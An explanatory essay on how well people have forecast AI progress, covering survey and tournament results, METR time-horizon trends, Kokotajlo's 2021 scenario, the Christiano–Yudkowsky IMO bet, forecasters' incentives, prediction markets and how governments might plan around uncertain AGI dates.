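Taylor scored twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated what AI would do. But Taylor chose predictions that were specific and interesting, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect dramatic progress. The one correct prediction came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who said that no AI would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

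Taylor finds that most predictions expected AI to advance faster than it did, while Todd finds that nearly everyone expected it to advance more slowly than it did. Their findings differ because they drew on different groups of forecasters. Taylor collected public statements, many of them bold, whereas Todd relied mainly on surveys, which also include people with nothing dramatic to announce.

### Whether the people who build AI forecast it best

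Todd ranks the groups by their record over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, a forecast of six to eighteen months would have done well.

Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if it was about Anthropic. By Cherny's account, AI was writing nearly all of the company's code about ten months after Amodei predicted it would do so in three to six. But the rule is loose, because an event can take three times as long as predicted and still fit. Anthropic predicted powerful AI up to 24 months ahead, so its forecast would fit the rule if powerful AI arrived at any time up to March 2031. The rule is also based on short forecasts and may not work for longer ones.

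The leaders have an advantage because they know about models their companies haven't released. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next few months, but they can't tell from it how many problems remain before AGI.

People who build AI do not necessarily forecast it well. The respondents to the 2022 survey had all published at leading AI conferences, yet they failed to predict what a chatbot would do three months later. They expected too little even though, as Sarma and colleagues warn, such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, neither of whom builds AI models for a living, came third and 14th among the AI Digest's 421 respondents.

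Superforecasters don't always predict slower progress than experts, either. When LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. METR put this time horizon at 3.1 hours in May, so it needs 1.4 more doublings to reach eight. That would happen by about the end of January 2027 if it doubled every 196 days, and by November 2026 if it doubled every 129. Both forecasts are probably too late again, the experts' by more.

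The comparison with company leaders is also unfair. LEAP's members answered fixed questions with figures, while the leaders chose what to predict and mostly gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. And someone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled in a period of rapid progress. A judge could tell skill from habit only if the same people also correctly predicted a slowdown, or at least distinguished the areas of fast progress from the slow ones.

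A larger test of AI forecasts will come in 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Anthropic staff and American adults, in which 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by that year. More than half of the staff also think that AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of their present job by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The first question is more useful for comparing the two groups, because they disagree about the same event. On the second, a programmer and a nurse are making predictions about different jobs and could both be right.

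Forecasters who do best on short-term questions might not be more reliable about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that the two sides can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, takes high scores as a sign that AGI is near, while Ege Erdil thinks they are much weaker evidence.

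### Whether anyone beat the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did worse than the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the existing trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual ones by about one standard deviation, a large gain. It was perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat continuing the trend.

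Those results cover all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the results aren't enough to judge how well people forecast AI in particular.

LEAP's time horizon question allows a more direct test. The survey opened on 20 April 2026, 255 days before the end of the year, with the record at 1.5 hours. Continuing METR's long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every 196 days, gives

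1.5 × 2^(255/196) = 3.7 hours

and its faster recent trend, with a doubling every 129 days, gives

1.5 × 2^(255/129) = 5.9 hours.

The experts forecast 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. Extending either trend would have given a higher and more accurate forecast. Todd's forecast of 6 hours almost exactly matched the faster trend, so its success is better evidence for that trend than for any special insight of his.

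Todd's earlier forecasts were too slow partly because he had split the difference between the two trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so after a rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

Extrapolating the recent trend would have produced a revenue forecast that was far too low. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to keep doubling or tripling, but it grew 4.8 times. Extrapolation would also have missed the change of pace in 2024, since nothing in the earlier data indicated that doubling would become faster. A forecaster could beat the trend by predicting such changes. A few people may have done this, but with so many forecasters, some would have guessed right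 by luck.

Forecasters have done better against a weaker baseline, Laplace's rule. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's combined forecasts clearly beat the rule, by 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all questions. The lead may be smaller on AI because AI is harder to forecast than other subjects, or because Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

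### How forecasts should change over time

There is also a way to test AGI forecasts before AGI arrives, by looking at how they change. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and expects to raise that to 40% next year. They already have a reason to think 30% is too low, so they should raise it now. For a sensible forecaster,

probability today = average of the probabilities they might hold next year

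where the average is weighted by how likely each one is. New evidence can move a forecast a long way, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction.

The rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to the median date. If AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, the median date is always about 23 years away. It moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Alexander found that the median dates for the 32 milestones typically moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, which he took as a sign that researchers partly just name a wait that feels comfortable. Some of that movement could be legitimate, but the poker date wrongly moved from 2019 to 2027 after AI had already succeeded.

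Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have moved earlier. The combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A year later it was 2047, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes as 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The forecast for full automation of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results under the words "sooner than we thought".

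A jump of 13 years in one year sounds like proof that the 2022 forecast was careless. It looks smaller as a change in probability. Suppose the chance of HLMI is the same every year. A median of 2060, seen from 2022, then implies a probability of

1 − 0.5^(25/38) = 37%

that HLMI arrives by 2047. The 2023 survey put this at 50%. (A constant yearly chance also fits the 2023 answers fairly well. It implies 11% by 2027, and the survey's figure was 10%.) So the researchers moved from 37% to 50%, in a year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. That is a reasonable response to surprising news.

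The respondents had also changed. Only about 6% of those who answered in 2022 had taken part in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts recruited from six conferences and journals instead of two. Part of the shift may therefore reflect a change in who answered rather than people changing their minds.

Researchers' survey forecasts moved earlier in 2022, 2023 and 2024, which is weak evidence that they drift predictably. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, all three would be earlier one time in eight. Showing that researchers regularly react too slowly would take many more surveys.

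LEAP provides a better test because the same people answer repeatedly. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants barely changed their ratings, but 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. One rise over nine months could be a response to news, but a rise in every survey for several years would be hard to explain that way.

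Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters reacted too slowly in 2026. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led people to predict earlier dates. He wrote that they were correcting past failures to update, because the companies had already described their rapid internal progress. If he is right, an attentive observer could have predicted those revisions months in advance, which the rule forbids. The AI Futures Project's dates are a less clear case, because they moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026 rather than drifting steadily in one direction.

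Dates can also move too much. If no change in a probability is predictable, there is a limit to how far it should move in total before the question is settled. For a forecast that starts at p, the squares of all its changes should add up, on average, to

p × (1 − p)

because the forecast must finish at 1, with probability p, or at 0. A forecast that starts at 30% therefore has an average allowance of 0.21. If it goes from 30% to 60%, back to 35% and up to 70%, the squares already come to 0.28. A single case could be bad luck, but a forecaster who regularly exceeds the allowance is overreacting to news.

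According to Alexander, the forecast date for AGI on one popular Metaculus question fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, when Google published results that mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. A large jump followed by a reversal suggests that at least one of the two moves was a mistake.

A forecast can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Someone who says 2050 every year has no drift and no excess movement, but may have ignored all the evidence. Failing the tests is more informative, because it reveals a mistake before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. Readers can also correct for the mistake. Anyone who expects the next survey of researchers to produce an earlier date than the last one should already be using an earlier date.

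## Predictions that can be shown wrong, and the incentives behind them

Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 may have to wait four years to find out whether they were right. Predictions of particular research advances over the next year or two could be checked much sooner.

They would also show which part of the reasoning had failed. Two forecasters might both expect AGI by 2030, one because they think computing power will keep growing and the other because they think researchers will find a way for AI to learn continuously. If AI still can't learn continuously in 2028, the second forecaster would have reason to doubt their forecast, but the first might not.

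Some evidence suggests that feedback improves forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters still expected too little. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to identify people with good records so that their forecasts can be given more weight.

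### What a checkable prediction needs

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* reproduces the rules for one of these questions, about the best score achieved by 30 June of each year on MATH, a set of competition problems. Developers could train a model on anything except the test problems. They didn't have to release the model, but they had to report the score in a paper or through an official channel. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases.

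These rules specify the advance, the measure, the deadline and the judge, so a forecaster only has to add a probability to get a prediction that anyone can score. To test a theory of AI progress, the forecaster should also write down which result would count against the theory, because otherwise they can blame a bad result on the test.

Even careful forecasters can word a prediction in a way that makes it hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions that the blog published in January. One gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough to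 write the paper. The forecaster, who had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, called the result ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". Stating in January whether people could help with the writing would have removed the ambiguity.

Some important abilities have no numerical measure. Muehlhauser notes that a forecaster can make almost any vague prediction checkable by appointing someone to judge it, but this is often too expensive.

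### Turning "AGI by 2030" into five predictions

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another expects it after 2045. They could each give probabilities for the five events in this table, all of which have deadlines within about two years. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Obstacle | Event | Deadline | Possible judge | Expects AGI by 2030 | Expects AGI after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
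| Learning on the job | Over four weeks on an unfamiliar software project, an AI agent improves at least half as much as newly hired engineers do | End of 2027 | METR | 60% | 15% |
| Inventing training methods | AI matches the gains from two out of four methods that people published after its training data ended | End of 2027 | Epoch AI | 70% | 25% |
| Working with other people | AI agents organise ten weddings for 100 guests, and eight of the couples never have to step in | End of 2027 | The couples | 60% | 30% |
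| Choosing what to research | Researchers who don't know the source find AI's ideas for experiments useful as often as their colleagues' ideas | Mid-2028 | A panel of researchers | 60% | 20% |
| Ordinary office work | AI completes 80% of the requests from an AI company's staff that would take a person eight hours | End of 2028 | An outside auditor | 65% | 20% |

People have already made predictions about the first obstacle, learning on the job. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that a small, constantly learning model would match GPT-4 within six months. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, continual learning arrives in early 2027. That date is close enough to be useful, but testing the prediction requires a measure of continual learning. The table compares an agent's improvement with that of new employees, so an AI can't pass just by starting out good at programming.

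The event for training methods extends Epoch AI's October test, in which the best model achieved 15% of the gain from one human method. Using four methods makes the result less likely to depend on one unusually hard case.

The blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of organising a wedding by the end of 2026. In August the blog judged this far from happening, because AI agents still lacked the reliability and judgement for such a large project.

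The deadline for office work, the end of 2028, is based on a trend in the length of requests AI can complete. Naam estimates that AI could complete about 80% of 12-minute requests at OpenAI in September 2026. Going from 12 minutes to eight hours at the same success rate takes log₂(480 ÷ 12), or about 5.3, doublings. AI would get there in mid-2028 if each doubling took four months and in late 2029 if each took seven, so the deadline falls between the two. The auditor would have to exclude requests that nobody could complete.

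Each result should change how much a reader trusts the two forecasters. Suppose the reader starts out finding them equally believable. If AI fails the test of learning on the job, the probability that the short-timeline forecaster has the better theory becomes

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.85) = 32%

and if AI passes, it becomes

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%.

It also matters which tasks AI fails at. If it matched human training methods and handled most office requests but failed at weddings and at choosing experiments, that would suggest that current training works mainly where a computer can check the answer, a limit that more computing power might not fix. If it failed only at learning on the job, the missing piece would be much more specific, and a single discovery might supply it.

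Splitting a forecast into separate requirements can also expose a contradiction before any deadline passes. If AGI requires the ability to learn on the job, then AGI by 2030 can't be more likely than AI with that ability by 2030. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance but gives this requirement only 50% has to change one of the numbers.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the next five years. He described a plausible 2022, then assumed it had happened and described 2023, and so on. In the story, companies in 2025 have stopped trying to make models bigger and instead let them run longer before answering. In 2026, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work, but world economic growth hasn't sped up.

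*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) divides the forecast's text for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and rates 19 as fully correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 predictions fully correct for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. Predictions about technology seemed more accurate than those about society. One person made the ratings, mostly from intuition and after about an hour's work.

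Other people rated some of the same claims differently. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the models of 2023. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions. But in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) treats it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Defining "substantially bigger" with a threshold, such as twice the computing power of the largest model of 2023, would have prevented the disagreement.

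Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories, which he now thinks was probably wrong. He told Collier that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but that his predictions weren't quantitative enough to show by how much. He also thinks he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

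The story has no probabilities, so nobody can say whether 19 out of 35 is better or worse than he should have expected. If he had been 80% sure of every statement, he should have expected about 28 to be correct, and the chance of all 35 being correct would have been

0.8³⁵ = 0.04%

or about 1 in 2,500. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so it makes sense to grade the statements separately.

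The story also lacks a baseline. Kokotajlo challenged later critics to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021. The request is fair, because many of his statements may have seemed obvious to people who followed AI closely at the time, and a rival story would help show which ones.

He recommends writing scenarios in addition to ordinary forecasts. Writing one made him ask questions he wouldn't otherwise have thought of, and sometimes a possibility that sounded absurd turned out to consist of steps that each made sense. A forecaster can then turn the most important steps into dated predictions.

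### Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made much narrower predictions about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the world's best high-school students attempt six problems over two days. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

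They bet credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally before should trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much afterwards. If AI failed, the evidence would favour Christiano by only

(1 − 0.08) ÷ (1 − 0.16) = 1.1.

The stakes were lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely, and Christiano would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky made the more surprising claim.

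Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude, which few forecasters do. If AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with a cash stake and a named adjudicator, but still asks readers how winning such a bet could change people's minds.

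Christiano later posted rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The AI would get no partial credit and would have 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems, and they couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

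The deadline was also unclear, because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% for the later deadline.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-level IMO results. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, whereas OpenAI, which hadn't entered, evaluated its own model. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI said it had followed the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the Manifold market paid out.

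Yudkowsky won, but neither forecast was good. His Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The result is also weaker evidence about AI than Christiano expected in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were easy or medium by the contest's standards, and that AI could already solve problems of that difficulty. The sixth was extremely hard, and neither company's model solved it. Only one other contest since 2000 had so few hard problems. AI therefore won gold in a year when solving the easy and medium problems was enough.

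Christiano may still have been right to plan a large change of mind. Someone who had seen no AI progress since 2022 would have learned a lot from the gold medal, but by July 2025 people had already learned most of this from smaller advances. Christiano had also worried in 2022 that a gold medal might depend on an easy set of problems, so he separately gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which was a better test of the ability he doubted. AI passed that test at the next contest, in July 2026, when several systems got full marks.

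After the result, one reader of Christiano's post wrote that they had lost track of which theories the bet was supposed to distinguish between. Christiano had warned that it wouldn't distinguish between many. He called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky couldn't find a clear disagreement about their deeper views that would be settled in time. The bet took three and a half years to produce one modest piece of evidence, which is why he wanted a larger collection of bets.

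### Whether developers' incentives show what comes next

Forecasters can use AI developers' incentives to predict which abilities will improve first. Developers have most reason to work on tasks where success is valuable and easy to check. On this theory, AI should get better at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, before it gets better at tasks like planning weddings.

The theory fits what has happened, but it's easy to fit a theory to known results. A better test is whether anyone used it to make correct predictions beforehand.

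Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. This was the clearest statement of the idea, but it came only in July 2025, when AI was already winning gold at the IMO.

Two years earlier, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) predicted, as his median expectation, that the leading AI model of 2030 would have superhuman abilities in coding, hacking and mathematics. He picked the right fields well in advance, although he may have expected progress in them to take longer. His forecast supports the incentive theory only to the extent that he chose those fields because of incentives.

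Other forecasts from that period count against the theory, or at least against the idea that people were using it. In 2022 Christiano noted that theorem proving had received little investment and had relatively little economic impact. A forecaster who judged by money would have expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than in other fields. The AI researchers surveyed that year didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal until 2037.

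Kokotajlo's biggest technical mistake is better evidence for the theory. He expected companies to train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, where it is easy to check who won, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He told Collier he should have done more rough calculations about the business side, because processing video games is expensive and an AI that plays them would bring in little extra revenue.

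These cases suggest that being easy to check matters more than bringing in revenue. Code does both. Mathematics earned little, but Axios describes Google and OpenAI as racing to build the best model for mathematics and reasoning, so prestige may have been a sufficient reward. Weddings have obvious demand but no automatic way to check the work.

Forecasters can test the theory properly by using it to make predictions now. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027 AI will have improved much more at laying out computer chips, which a simulator can check, than at editing novels. If editing improved just as fast, that would count against the theory.

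### What forecasters gain from the dates they give

Forecasters have incentives other than being accurate, and these may be stronger. The head of an AI company needs investors and recruits, who are easier to attract if AGI seems close. An organisation that works on AI risk gets more attention and donations when the danger seems urgent. A critic of the industry can build an audience by calling its claims hype. A precise, early date also makes a better headline than a wide range.

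Forecasters with a stake in the answer may also control the evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that much of what outsiders know about AI's contribution to AI research comes from staff at the leading companies, who have reasons to emphasise that contribution.

Distant dates appeal to forecasters for a different reason. Someone who predicts AGI in 2050 sounds thoughtful today and will probably never have to answer for being wrong. This incentive could explain why forecasters have so often put AI 15 to 25 years away, but so could honest uncertainty.

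Reputation can distort a forecast even when no money is involved. Christiano first thought that an IMO gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems. He later wrote on Manifold that wanting to stay consistent with his first estimate had kept his final number too low. Social pressure can also push forecasts too low. Planned Obsolescence mentions that several respected colleagues thought its January forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish, but most of those forecasts turned out to be about right or too cautious.

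Company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong. Superforecasters, who have no such motive, have recently made larger errors in the other direction. A reader who knows only the motive can't tell how much to correct for it. A record of scored predictions would show whether a forecaster is regularly too early, and by how much.

### How scoring rules and bets change the incentives

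Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. Muehlhauser found that in some long-range forecasting studies, researchers planned to check the results but used scoring rules that were not proper, so forecasters could have had a reason to exaggerate.

A proper rule only helps if the forecaster cares about the score. Someone who believes that AGI by 2030 has a 30% chance but announces 60% makes their expected Brier score worse by

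(0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09.

Forecasters may accept a worse score if giving a higher number than they believe brings in a large donation. Competitions can also undo a scoring rule's incentive to be honest. When only the winner gets a prize, an honest forecaster will often lose to someone who made extreme guesses and got lucky.

People who bet on their forecasts can lose money by exaggerating. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, the price implies roughly a 40% chance of the event, and anyone who disagrees can profit by trading.

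The Manifold market on the IMO bet did better than either of the two experts. In early 2022 its price was around 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. But few people were trading, and one of them had just pushed the price down from 58%, so the 40% was largely that person's opinion.

That trader then complained that the bet would lock up their money for years. This is a serious problem for markets on distant events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 costs 15 cents, and a trader thinks the real chance is 5%. They can buy the opposite contract for 85 cents and expect to get back 95 cents on average, a gain of 12% over nine years, or about 1.2% a year. Most traders could earn more from a savings account, so they would leave the price at 15 cents even if they thought it should be 5. Commenters on Christiano's post discussed remedies such as interest-free loans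 for small bets and contracts on what the market price would be in a few months.

AGI creates a further problem, because money may be worth much less after it arrives, either because goods are plentiful or because nobody is left to spend it. Suppose a trader gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance but expects a dollar after AGI to be worth only 20 cents to them. They will pay at most

0.6 × 0.2 = $0.12

for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives. The market would then show 12%, even if everyone in it believed 60%.

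The doubter could get around this by paying first. They could give the believer $100 today and get back $200 at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance expects to repay $80 on average, and someone who gives it 10% expects to receive $180, so both should like the deal. But the doubter has to trust the believer to repay. The believer could also borrow the $100 from a bank at 5% interest and owe only about $122 at the end of 2030.

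The wording of a contract can affect its price as much as traders' beliefs do. On Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, about the 2025 contest, one trader noted that the price was 70% while real-money markets were at about 30%. Another guessed that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI. If so, both prices could have been reasonable.

Bets on research advances avoid the worst of these problems because they pay out within a year or two, when money is still useful. They can still suffer from thin trading and bad wording.

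### Ways that milestones can mislead

AI can pass a milestone and still be far from AGI, as it was when it mastered chess. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left. This is a good reason to choose milestones that AGI requires and to treat a missed milestone as stronger evidence than a passed one. For example, AGI by 2030 becomes very unlikely if AI still can't learn on the job by the end of 2029, but some other obstacle may remain even if it learns to do so in 2027.

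Forecasters may also choose milestones for being easy to measure rather than for being important. Planned Obsolescence admits it picked its ten milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. By August, AI had met or arguably met four of them, and the blog estimated that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than expected. That figure probably overstates progress on work that is harder to define. Human judges can help assess such work, so three of the five events in the worked example rely on people's opinions instead of an automatic score.

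Once a benchmark becomes a target, developers may train for it, and a high score is then weaker evidence of general ability. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4 guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, an exam in many subjects, so it may have seen the questions during training. They also report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and that the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this.

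The IMO is less vulnerable because its problems are new every year. In the worked example, Epoch AI would similarly have to choose training methods published after the model's training ended. New tests cost more, and their scores are comparable across years only if the difficulty stays about the same, which was a problem with the 2025 contest.

Predictions can also change what happens, as Marx's forecast of revolution did. The chip industry came to use Moore's law as a timetable. Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. A prediction that AI will soon be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks might instead lead companies to add safeguards that stop it from doing so. The forecast would then look wrong because companies had acted on it.

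Stating the conditions of a forecast helps here too, and makes the forecast more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance.

### Planning for several dates

Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for a range of dates instead of choosing the most likely one. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for an attack even though they consider it unlikely, because it would be so damaging.

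They divide policies by what should prompt them. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects, such as job losses, but governments need to set up the programmes in advance because passing laws and building capacity take years.

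The plan also needs agreed triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either event would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

These triggers need the same precision as any other prediction. For example, a trigger might be an AI that can complete a two-week project, or 80 hours of work. In May 2026, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at 50% success to be about 16 hours or more. If that doubles every 129 days, it will reach 80 hours by about March 2027. The horizon at 80% success was only 3.1 hours, which would reach 80 hours in about January 2028 on the same trend. If the trigger doesn't specify a success rate, two officials could disagree for ten months about whether it has been met.

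Sarma and colleagues would use triggers to start a review rather than an automatic response, because they doubt that anyone can specify the right threshold and the right response years ahead. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A review avoids committing a government to a bad plan, but it also lets officials who don't want to act explain each trigger away. Agreeing in advance on who conducts the review, and publishing its conclusions, would make that harder.

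Planners who prepare for several dates still need forecasts. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the trigger for building it comes one year before the danger, the safeguard will be two years late. Planners therefore have to estimate how much warning each trigger gives. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, there may be no time to observe, review and respond. They recommend starting now on preparations that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test new models.
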